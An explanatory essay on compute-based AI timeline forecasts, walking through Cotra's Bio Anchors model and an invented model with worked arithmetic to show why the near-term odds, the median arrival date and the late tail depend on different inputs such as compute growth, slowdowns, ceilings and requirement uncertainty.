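# Why the median and the tails of AI timeline forecasts depend on different inputs

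## How does a compute-based model turn assumptions into a spread of arrival dates?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or effect. Many of the best-known forecasts are about transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because nobody can name the year with much confidence, forecasters publish a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date and reserves some probability for no arrival. Compute-based models build this distribution from estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone will be able to afford that much.

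A single timeline distribution can give two answers that seem to disagree. In the early 2020s Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in forecasting contests, gave a 28% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2043, according to a review of published timelines by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. (Samotsvety's threshold was a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, rather than transformative AI.) Someone who hears only "28% by 2030" will reasonably think the matter urgent, while someone who hears only "2043" will just as reasonably think there is time.

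Bio Anchors is a compute-based model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. On releasing it in her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", mostly because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed. The model is still a useful example because its inputs and outputs are public. Anyone can open the spreadsheet, change one input and see how much each output moves, which modellers call a sensitivity analysis.

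### How much computation would be enough?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), or Bio Anchors, starts by estimating how much computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer would need to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody has trained such a model, so the requirement can't be measured, and sensible guesses differ by many orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Cotra therefore used a requirement distribution, a probability distribution over how much computation would be enough. She based it on six biological "anchors", each of which treats a different natural quantity as the best available guide.

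| Anchor | What it takes as its guide | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A neural network on the scale of the brain, learning from tasks of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | Processing on the scale of the brain, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
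| Medium-horizon network | The same network, learning from tasks of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, learning from tasks of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% | 100% |

The lifetime and evolution figures come from multiplication. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds to reach peak productivity, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra doubted that engineers would match the efficiency of human learning, so she raised the median by a factor of a thousand, and a later correction raised it to 10²⁸. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system performing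 about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like a nematode worm's, which makes 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three network anchors need a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon, is roughly how many subjective seconds of activity it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped. N is the number of stretches of length H that training has to cover. It grows roughly as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network) to the power 0.8.

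Cotra assumed the same F and the same parameter count, about 3 × 10¹⁴, for all three network anchors. Only H differs between them, and because H is a multiplier, each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the training compute by three orders of magnitude or a little more. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of one to 32 years but fewer than a billion parameters. A model with so few parameters needs far less data, so the genome median is just below the medium-horizon median despite the long horizon.

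Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Its value depends on whether an AI system can learn long, difficult work from short training tasks. Writing an essay looks like a task of several hours, but a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can perhaps produce the essay by repeating that step. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, the short horizon is about right. If transformative work instead requires a skill like learning a new field over many months, and a model can acquire that skill only by practising it at full length, training has to include many month-long episodes and takes a million times as much compute. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of the model, that its technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

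Cotra then reduced the probability that each anchor gave to low compute requirements. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2019. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ to roughly zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's, and it hardly changed the other anchors.

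In the last step, Cotra scaled each anchor's whole distribution by its weight, which is her probability that the true minimum requirement falls about where that anchor predicts. She then added the scaled distributions together, so the result covers the full range of the anchors. Alexander describes this step as a weighted average of the anchors, which can mislead because it could be read as averaging the six medians, and that would give a single number.

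The weights are judgements, and she said how far a reasonable person might depart from them. She gave 80% to the long-horizon network, or something needing less compute, being enough, and thought someone else might reasonably say a third. She gave 10% to "none of these" and thought 25% defensible. In that case she assumed no transformative AI this century, so a tenth of the forecast's probability has no arrival date.

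### When could somebody afford it?

The rest of the model projects how much compute the largest training run could use in each year, based on three inputs.

Bio Anchors assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount doubles every two years after that. The figure covers only the final run, not the experiments and salaries behind it. The model also assumes that a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of a FLOP halves every two and a half years. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, and in the model they halve the training requirement every two to three years, depending on the anchor.

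Each trend also has a ceiling beyond which the input cannot grow. In its illustrated guide to the model, Epoch AI puts the spending ceiling at 1% of the largest country's GDP. The binding date is the year when a ceiling or slowdown starts to hold back the total.

Multiplied together, the three inputs give effective compute, the computation that goes into training multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a reference year:

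effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Cotra's spreadsheet instead leaves the computation in ordinary FLOP and lowers the requirement as algorithms improve. Dividing the requirement by a factor gives the same arrival date as multiplying the computation by it, but effective compute is convenient because the requirement stays fixed and only the computation changes.

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2030, spending has grown 5.7-fold and each dollar buys four times as much, which gives about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every two years from 2025, effective compute in 2030 is another 5.7 times higher, or roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is above the median of the lifetime anchor and more than two orders of magnitude below that of the next anchor. On a logarithmic scale, spending adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year,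 falling prices add 0.12 and better algorithms add 0.15, for a total of about 0.4 a year until a ceiling limits growth.

The growth rate of available compute converts uncertainty about the FLOP requirement into uncertainty about the arrival date. The lifetime and evolution medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, compute takes about thirty years to grow from one to the other, and longer once growth slows. Uncertainty about the requirement by a factor of a thousand makes the date uncertain by about seven years, even if future spending and prices are known perfectly.

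Bio Anchors treats spending and prices as if they were known, with a single path for each, so nearly all the spread in its dates comes from the compute requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that this makes the model overconfident, because the halving times are uncertain too. A modeller who agrees can use a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives every input its own range and runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. This usually widens the spread of dates without changing the model's structure.

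### Reading the curve

The last step resembles saving for a house without knowing its price. You have a fair idea of how your savings will grow and a range of guesses about the price. The chance that you can buy by 2040 is the chance that the price turns out to be no more than you will have by then. In the same way,

probability of arrival by year y = probability that the requirement ≤ effective compute in year y

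Calculating the probability of arrival by each year produces a cumulative curve, which can only rise or stay flat. For Bio Anchors, Epoch AI puts that probability at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between the heights of the cumulative curve at those dates. Bio Anchors puts 39 percentage points on 2030 to 2050, almost two points a year, and 31 points on the following fifty years, about 0.6 points a year. Another 22% covers arrival after 2100 or no arrival at all.

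The median date is the year the curve crosses 50%, which is 2052 for Bio Anchors. That is when effective compute reaches the median of the requirement distribution. The running total in the table shows that this median requirement lies within the medium-horizon anchor, since the three anchors that require less compute add up to only 35%.

The near-term tail, the probability of arrival before 2030, is the height of the curve at that year, which is 8%. The late tail, the probability of arrival after 2060 or never, is 100% minus the height of the curve at 2060. Epoch AI's figures do not include a value for 2060, but the curve is between 50% and 78% by then, so the late tail is between 22% and 50%.

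Two forecasts can nearly agree at one date and differ widely at another. Epoch AI's review also covers a model by Tom Davidson that relies mainly on base rates, estimating the chance of success in a research field from how many years it has gone without success. That model gives a 6% chance of arrival by 2030, two points below Bio Anchors. By 2050 it gives only 11%, against 47% for Bio Anchors, and by 2100 only 20%, so its median is after 2100. A forecast whose cumulative probability never reaches 50% has no median date, although its near-term tail is still well defined.

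The Bio Anchors curve shows when somebody could afford the training run, which Cotra used as a stand-in for when transformative AI would arrive. She expected the curve to be too high over the first few years, because regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could hold up a developer who already had the money. Beyond about fifty years she expected it to be too low, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. The early part of the curve has since turned out to be too low as well, because effective compute grew faster than the model assumed.

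## Why can an input move the median and leave the odds of early arrival unchanged?

How fast compute grows in the 2030s can't change what a developer can afford in 2029, but if the median date falls after 2030, it can determine whether that date is 2032 or 2043. Much of the difference between the near-term tail and the median comes from this timing. The formulas give the size of each effect and also show a less obvious cause, which is that a small shortfall takes many years to make up when compute grows slowly.

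### An invented model

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a model much simpler than Bio Anchors, with invented numbers. Suppose the compute requirement has a median of 10³³ FLOP, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2.5 OOM. About two-thirds of the probability lies within 2.5 OOM of the median. The largest training run has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute at the start of 2026, which is also the reference year for algorithms. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until the start of 2030, then by 0.3 OOM a year until it reaches a ceiling of 10³⁶ FLOP.

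Some evidence supports the growth rates. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, or just over 1 OOM a year, according to figures reported by Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that the trends behind this growth, such as investment, hardware and energy supply, can probably continue until 2030. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that bottlenecks in investment and research staff will probably start around 2030 and slow progress a good deal unless artificial general intelligence has arrived by then.

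Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) offers a way to guess the later rate. Nesov estimated that the compute in frontier training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing 1.4-fold and bigger budgets the rest. On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubted that anyone would pay the $770 billion unless AI had first crossed some important capability thresholds. Once budgets stop rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, which is 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale.

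That figure leaves out algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and derive that it slows in the same proportion as compute growth. Dividing 1 OOM a year by 3.7 gives 0.27, close to the 0.3 in the invented model. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, because it excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research without more compute.

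With these inputs, effective compute reaches 10³¹ FLOP at the start of 2030. That is 0.8 standard deviations below the median requirement, and a normal distribution has 21% of its probability below that point. The remaining 2 OOM take 6.7 years at 0.3 OOM a year, so the median date is 2036.7. Effective compute hits the ceiling ten years later, in 2046.7. The ceiling is 1.2 standard deviations above the median requirement, so the late tail consists entirely of the 11.5% probability on requirements above the ceiling, which are never met.

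The distribution puts 0.8% of its probability below 10²⁷ FLOP, a level that developers in the model have already reached without producing transformative AI. Trimming that 0.8%, as Cotra did with her anchors, would lower the near-term tail from 21.2% to 20.5% and hardly move the median, so the figures below include it.

### The effect on a probability

Write e(t) for the logarithm of effective compute at date t, so that e is 31 at the start of 2030. Write F(x) for the probability that the requirement is 10ˣ FLOP or less. (This F has nothing to do with the F in Cotra's formula for training compute.) Reading a probability off the curve then means calculating

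P(arrival by t) = F(e(t))

Now change one of the inputs to effective compute a little, for instance the price of chips. The probability changes by

change in P(arrival by t) ≈ f(e(t)) × change in e(t)

where f is the density of F, meaning the amount of probability per OOM around a given level of compute. So the probability of arrival by 2030 moves by the extra compute available in 2030, multiplied by how much probability lies around the level that compute has reached. In the invented model the density at 10³¹ FLOP is about 12 percentage points per OOM, and an extra half an OOM in 2030 therefore adds about 6 points.

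The approximation is less accurate for larger changes because the density falls with distance from the median. Removing a full OOM in 2030 lowers the probability by 10 points, while the formula gives 12.

Bio Anchors had a much lower density at the near end than the invented model. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra tried out changes to her spreadsheet. Raising current spending on the largest training run from $1 billion to $100 billion (2 OOM) raised the probability of arrival within five years from 3% to 10%. That is about 3.5 points per OOM, less than a third of the invented model's density. Two forecasters can agree about every trend in compute and still disagree about how much a spending boom matters for the next few years, because one of them puts more probability on compute requirements within reach.

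For an input that is a growth rate, the change in e(t) depends on how long the new rate has been running:

change in e(t) = change in growth rate × years since the change began

If compute grows 0.1 OOM a year more slowly from the start of 2026, it is 0.4 OOM lower in 2030. If the same slowdown begins in 2030, the loss is zero in 2030 and reaches 1 OOM in 2040. Multiplying the 2030 loss by the density then gives zero, so growth after 2030 has no effect on the near-term tail.

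A change that begins immediately affects the probability of arrival by every date, but it moves the probabilities for early dates by far fewer percentage points. When Cotra set algorithmic progress to zero in her spreadsheet, the probability of arrival by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, while the probability by 2100 fell from about 80% to 60%.

### The effect on the median date

The median date, T, when effective compute reaches the median requirement, solves

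F(e(T)) = 0.5

Suppose an input changes and effective compute at the old median date turns out lower than before. Compute then has to grow for a while longer to reach the same level, and how much longer depends on how fast it is growing at that point:

change in median date ≈ −(change in e at T) ÷ (growth rate of e at T)

The minus sign is there because more compute brings the date forward. Dividing OOMs by OOMs per year gives years. A shortfall of 1 OOM delays the median by one year at 1 OOM a year, and by 3.3 years at 0.3 OOM a year.

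The density f no longer appears in this formula. In general, a quantile (a point with a fixed share of the probability below it, such as the median) moves by minus the change in cumulative probability at that point, divided by the density there. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026), a paper about reserve capacity in electricity grids, contains a short proof. For arrival dates, the change in cumulative probability is f times the change in e, and the density of dates is f times the growth rate of e, so f cancels.

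Because of this cancellation, forecasters who agree on the median requirement and the path of compute will agree on the median date and on how many years a slowdown would delay it, even if one is far more certain about the requirement than the other. They can still disagree about the odds of early arrival.

The growth rate at the median date is the only term left in the formula, which is why slow growth matters so much. By Nesov's figures, training compute was on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years.

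Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern for a different threshold. They forecast the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, the length of software task, judged by how long it takes people, that AI agents complete with a given reliability. This had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected it forward using OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delays the date when agents complete month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. For 80% reliability, which takes longer to reach, the delay is seven years.

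The slowdown is the same in both cases, but when it begins, more progress is still needed to reach the harder milestone. The forecast assumes a constant relationship between compute and time horizon, which the three researchers checked in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single straight line on logarithmic axes fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The researchers did not consider this decisive, partly because the trend seemed to flatten towards the top.

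### One change at a time

Each row of the table changes one input of the invented model and keeps the others at their original values. The third column gives the year when effective compute reaches its ceiling.

| Change | Effective compute in 2030 | Ceiling reached | Before 2030 | Median date | After 2060 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³¹ | 2046.7 | 21% | 2036.7 | 11.5% |
| Growth after 2030 halved to 0.15 OOM a year | 10³¹ | 2063.3 | 21% | 2043.3 | 16% |
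| Slowdown delayed to 2032 | 10³¹ | 2042 | 21% | 2032 | 11.5% |
| Standard deviation of the requirement raised to 3.5 OOM | 10³¹ | 2046.7 | 28% | 2036.7 | 20% |
| Ceiling lowered to 10³⁴ | 10³¹ | 2040 | 21% | 2036.7 | 34% |
| Ceiling lowered to 3 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 2035 | 21% | none | 58% |
| Growth before 2030 lowered to 0.75 OOM a year | 10³⁰ | 2050 | 11.5% | 2040 | 11.5% |
| Median requirement raised to 10³⁴ | 10³¹ | 2046.7 | 11.5% | 2040 | 21% |

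(The figure 11.5% keeps turning up because 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP both happen to lie 3 OOM from the original median requirement.)

Halving compute growth after 2030 delays the median by 6.7 years. Compute has 2 OOM left to cover, which takes 2 ÷ 0.3 = 6.7 years at the original rate and 2 ÷ 0.15 = 13.3 years at the halved rate. The formula for small changes predicts only half of this delay because it doesn't account for compute also growing at the lower rate during the extra years. The late tail also rises, from 11.5% to 16%, because compute hasn't yet reached its ceiling in 2060. The additional 4.4 points are arrivals between 2060 and 2063.

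Delaying the slowdown by two years brings the median forward by almost five. Two years of growth at 1 OOM per year instead of 0.3 add 1.4 OOM, which would take 4.7 years to accumulate at the slower rate. It is reasonable to be uncertain by a couple of years about when a slowdown begins. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that AI progress lags behind compute because developers take time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

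Another commenter thought growth would become 2.8 times slower, rather than 3.7 times. In the invented model, the first figure means growth of about 0.36 OOM a year and a median of 2035.6, and the second means about 0.27 OOM a year and a median of 2037.4. None of these disagreements changes the 21% chance of early arrival.

By contrast, increasing the standard deviation of the requirement distribution moves probability from the middle to both ends, so both tails rise and the median stays the same. Part of the rise from 21% to 28% in the probability of arrival before 2030 is an artefact, because the wider distribution also puts more probability, 4.3%, on compute levels that developers have already passed. Trimming that probability leaves a 25% chance of arrival before 2030 and moves the median by about half a year.

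When Cotra replaced the weights on the anchors in her model with equal weights, the median and the probability of arrival within 30 years hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different.

Slower growth before 2030 moves both the near-term tail and the median, because the lost compute carries forward. In the invented model, compute stays 1 OOM behind until the ceiling lets it catch up, by 2050. A change that begins in the 2030s can't affect the odds of arrival before then, so inputs that take effect late are the main reason the median can move without the early odds.

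### When a limit starts to bind

The binding date tells a modeller which outputs a limit can affect. For a ceiling, it is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

binding date = current date + (ceiling − current level) ÷ growth rate

with both levels on a logarithmic scale. Any output that depends only on compute before the binding date stays the same whether the limit exists or not. In the invented model the slowdown binds in 2030, so it can affect the median and perhaps the late tail. The ceiling binds in 2046.7, so small changes to it affect only the late tail.

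A compute ceiling either leaves the median unchanged or removes it. Lowering the ceiling from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP triples the late tail but leaves the median at 2036.7, because compute passes the median requirement before it reaches the ceiling. Even a ceiling of 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP would give the same median, with 48% of the probability after 2060 or never. If the ceiling is below 10³³ FLOP, compute never reaches the median requirement and there is no median date. A model's median can therefore look stable even when a modest further cut to one of its ceilings would remove it.

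The ceilings in Bio Anchors take effect at different times. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives six orders of magnitude as the limit on how much cheaper hardware can get, which would take about 50 years to reach. Cotra told Filan that the limits on hardware and algorithms take hold after about 2060. Loosening them would raise the probability of arrival late in the century but barely change the probability of arrival before 2050.

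Spending reaches its limit sooner, in about 2050, though it would get there around 2035 if it doubled every year and not until 2070 if it doubled every three years. Raising the limit from 1% to 10% of GDP mostly affects the middle and later parts of the curve, because spending stays far below the limit for the next 15 years.

The spending limit also explains why the jump in current spending from $1 billion to $100 billion mattered most for the five-year odds. The limit, 1% of GDP, takes effect just before 2052, the model's median date, and both spending paths have converged on it by then. The median should therefore stay roughly where it was despite the hundredfold increase.

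*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that Cotra's curve flattens at its right-hand end because gains from algorithms stop after about 45 years and gains from cheaper hardware after about 50. After that, only spending grows, rising with the economy at around 3% a year. That is 0.013 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 78 years for a single OOM. Under the evolution anchor alone, the probability reaches 50% only around 2090 and is still about 50% in 2100. Raising the requirement by half an OOM there would add 39 years to the median date, so the exact year means very little.

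### Where the split fails

Some inputs move all three outputs, and raising the median requirement is the clearest example. Each extra OOM in the requirement has the same effect as removing an OOM of effective compute at every date, including at the ceiling. In the table, raising the requirement gives the same near-term tail and median as slower growth before 2030, but a late tail of 21% instead of 11.5%. The late tails differ because compute can catch up after slow early growth before it reaches the ceiling, while a higher requirement is permanently closer to the ceiling.

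Cotra called the amount of computation in the human brain the most important input to get right in Bio Anchors, since it feeds into every anchor, directly or indirectly. If the brain does ten times as much computation as she assumed, most of the requirement distribution moves up by about an order of magnitude, which makes early arrival less likely and the median later. To judge whether a new argument matters for 2030, a modeller should therefore ask whether it shifts the whole requirement distribution or only changes its spread.

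The near-term tail and the median also depend on the same inputs when the median date is already close. If the median requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP, the invented model would give a median date of 2029 and a 66% chance of arrival before 2030. Growth in the 2030s would then affect neither number. Forecasters with medians in the late 2020s disagree mainly about the requirement and current growth, and the date of a later slowdown affects only how wrong they might be.

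A real slowdown may also start earlier and more gradually than a kink at the start of 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This applies to a developer's total compute stock, and individual training runs may keep growing faster than that stock. If some of the delay reaches training runs before 2030, it lowers the odds of early arrival, as slower early growth does in the table.

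Changing one input at a time also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful because investors respond to results. Cotra's spending path depends on developers believing they have a good chance of building something extraordinary. Disappointing systems in 2028 would lower budgets in the 2030s, so a forecaster's reasons for expecting slow growth after 2030 may also affect their forecast for earlier years. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that uncertainty about the growth rates themselves thickens both the early and late tails.

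## What sets the probability of arrival before 2030?

In the invented model, effective compute grows from 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of 2026 to 10³¹ FLOP at the start of 2030. The near-term tail is the probability that the requirement lies in that range. It depends on the current level of effective compute, how far compute can grow in a few years, and how much of the requirement distribution lies just above the current level. Much of the growth will come from chips and data centres that companies have already ordered.

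Most of this probability comes late in the period. The model gives 1.5% to arrival in 2026, 3% to 2027, 6% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, so 2029 alone accounts for nearly half of the total. Small differences in how the deadline is worded therefore matter. Moving it from the start of 2030 to the end of that year raises the probability from 21% to 25%, even though growth has slowed by then.

### The cheap end of the requirement distribution

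Bio Anchors gives an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, nearly all of it from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, so it can contribute at most five of the eight points. The remaining three or more points depend on the short-horizon network needing much less compute than its median of 10³¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight because she saw only two ways it could be right. Either a transformative model might be thousands of times smaller than the brain and learn from tasks of one to ten seconds, or researchers might find a way, within a few years, to train a brain-sized model on far less data than the trends implied. But by her estimate, models in 2020 had learned from far more than one human lifetime of experience, about 100 lifetimes for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and about 10,000 for AlphaStar.

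The short-horizon anchor depends on how training is divided between quick skills and slow ones. In a simple model Cotra sketched, a share q of the training data goes to behaviours that play out over the shortest timescale, a share q of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one subjective second up to about 32 subjective years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes, within the short-horizon anchor's range. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 subjective years, longer than the long-horizon anchor's median. Because the horizon multiplies training compute, the compute requirements for these two values of q differ by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra had no measurement of q, and she thought differing intuitions about this question drove much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

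In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion about 2036. He finds it hard to imagine that enough compute will be available by then if long-horizon training is necessary. He still puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and has little sympathy for anyone below 10% or above 50%. Much of that range reflects how much weight a reasonable person could put on the anchors that require less compute.

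Forecasters can now also use existing systems to estimate the remaining distance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's measurements of coding time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. The group defines this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it, which is a lower bar than transformative AI. This method doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, but it does require a guess about how long the time horizon has to be. For the related milestone of serious self-improvement by AI systems, the group guessed between a few weeks and a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten.

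### What non-arrival rules out

If a developer has already trained a model with a given amount of effective compute and the result was not transformative, the requirement is probably higher than that amount. A forecaster can remove the probability below that level and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100% again. With c as the logarithm of the compute already used, and x as any higher level,

P(requirement ≤ 10ˣ, given no arrival so far) = (F(x) − F(c)) ÷ (1 − F(c))

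The table applies this to the invented model at the start of each year, assuming that transformative AI has still not arrived.

| Start of | Effective compute | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival before 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | 1.5% | 20.5% | 2036.8 |
| 2027 | 10²⁸ | 3% | 19% | 2036.9 |
| 2028 | 10²⁹ | 6% | 17% | 2037.2 |
| 2029 | 10³⁰ | 11% | 11% | 2037.9 |

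The chance of arrival in the coming year rises every year because compute is moving into a denser part of the distribution, but the chance of arrival before 2030 falls because less time is left. The median moves later by about a year in total. A forecaster's probability of arrival before 2030 may therefore fall from 20% in 2026 to 11% in 2029 only because three years have passed without arrival.

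The formula is too strict because it assumes that a model with enough compute would be transformative at once. Cotra's requirement allows researchers two to five years to learn to use a given amount of compute, so the true requirement could be an amount that developers reached last year. A company may also have had the money and spent it on something else. Cotra's own trimming of the anchors was more gradual, halving the probability at 10²⁵ FLOP, halfway along the range she reduced. Marius Hobbhahn thought even this was too harsh, because he found it plausible that a model only slightly larger than those of the early 2020s could be transformative.

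Alexander makes the stronger claim in Astral Codex Ten that observation has already ruled out the anchor based on horizons of seconds. He points out that by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were working through tasks that take hours, but I don't think this rules out the anchor.

Cotra's horizon is the length of task a model has to train on, while METR's is the length of task it can complete. Under the short-horizon anchor, training on short tasks would be enough for transformative AI at around 10³¹ FLOP. Ordinary results at lower levels of compute are evidence against the versions of that idea that require the least compute, but not against the others.

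### Compute that companies have already ordered

Today's level of effective compute is hard to measure because, while the operations in a training run can be counted, the gain from better algorithms has to be estimated and depends on the task. Astral Codex Ten explains that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

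To compare today's systems with a requirement stated in 2020 FLOP, a forecaster has to assume a rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's figure for 2020 to 2025 is 3.0-fold a year, which adds 2.4 OOM of effective compute over five years. The models of the early 2020s assumed 1.3-fold a year, which adds 0.6 OOM. Two forecasters could therefore differ by almost 2 OOM in their estimates of today's effective compute while agreeing on the amount of hardware.

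Hardware growth over the next few years is easier to foresee, because developers have to order chips and start building well before a training run. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, had doubled its shipments of computing power from the second quarter to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the newer ones were more powerful. These figures cover one supplier in one quarter, and developers also use their chips for experiments and serving customers. But most chips that shipped in 2026 will still be running in 2028, so a fall in investment in 2028 would come too late to undo much of the growth before 2030.

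Unlike hardware, algorithmic progress can't be ordered in advance. A little over half of the recent growth of about 1 OOM a year came from more computation, and the rest came from algorithms. In the invented model, halving hardware growth from the start of 2028 lowers the near-term tail from 21% to about 15%. Halving algorithmic progress has a larger effect, lowering the tail to about 12%, because that slowdown could begin immediately.

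### Why uncertain growth raises the early odds

Suppose effective compute in 2030 is equally likely to be 10²⁹ or 10³³ FLOP, rather than certain to be 10³¹. Compute then grows by either 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year from 2026. The chance of arrival before 2030 is 5.5% on the slow path and 50% on the fast one. The average is about 28%, up from 21%, although the middle estimate of compute hasn't changed.

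The two errors don't cancel because the requirement distribution gets denser towards its median. Two extra OOM of compute add 29 points to the probability, while losing two OOM removes only 16. For moderate uncertainty, the effect is roughly

rise in probability ≈ ½ × f′(e) × variance of e

where f′ is how fast the density increases with compute. In the example f′ is about 3.7 points per OOM squared and the variance is 4, which gives a rise of 7.4 points. The exact figure is 6.5.

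The median date stays at 2036.7. By then the slow path has reached 10³¹ FLOP and the fast path 10³⁵, which are two orders of magnitude below and above the median requirement. The probability of arrival by that date is 21% on the slow path and 79% on the fast path, for an average of 50%.

Uncertainty about compute growth can also lower the probability of arrival before 2030, if a forecaster expects compute to pass the median requirement before then. With a median requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, the same two paths reduce the probability from 66% to 61%.

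The effect of uncertainty about compute growth increases quickly with the length of the forecast. If the standard deviation for the annual growth rate is 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), the standard deviation for compute is 0.8 OOM after four years and 2 OOM after ten. With a central estimate of 10³¹ FLOP in 2030, this uncertainty adds about one percentage point to the probability of arrival before 2030 for a forecast made in 2026, and about five for one made in 2020.

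Hobbhahn called Bio Anchors overconfident because it left out this uncertainty. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, using distributions instead of single growth rates, could have shown that these inputs were crucial and assigned more probability to very early arrival. Tom Davidson's later model draws its inputs at random in Monte Carlo runs.

### The 2020 forecast in hindsight

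According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson's models projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. The gap is 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or nearly 5 OOM over a decade. (Compared with the growth Cotra assumed from 2025 onwards, it is about 0.6 OOM a year.) About three-quarters of the gap came from algorithmic progress. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs.

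Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. An older survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than the image study found, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI.

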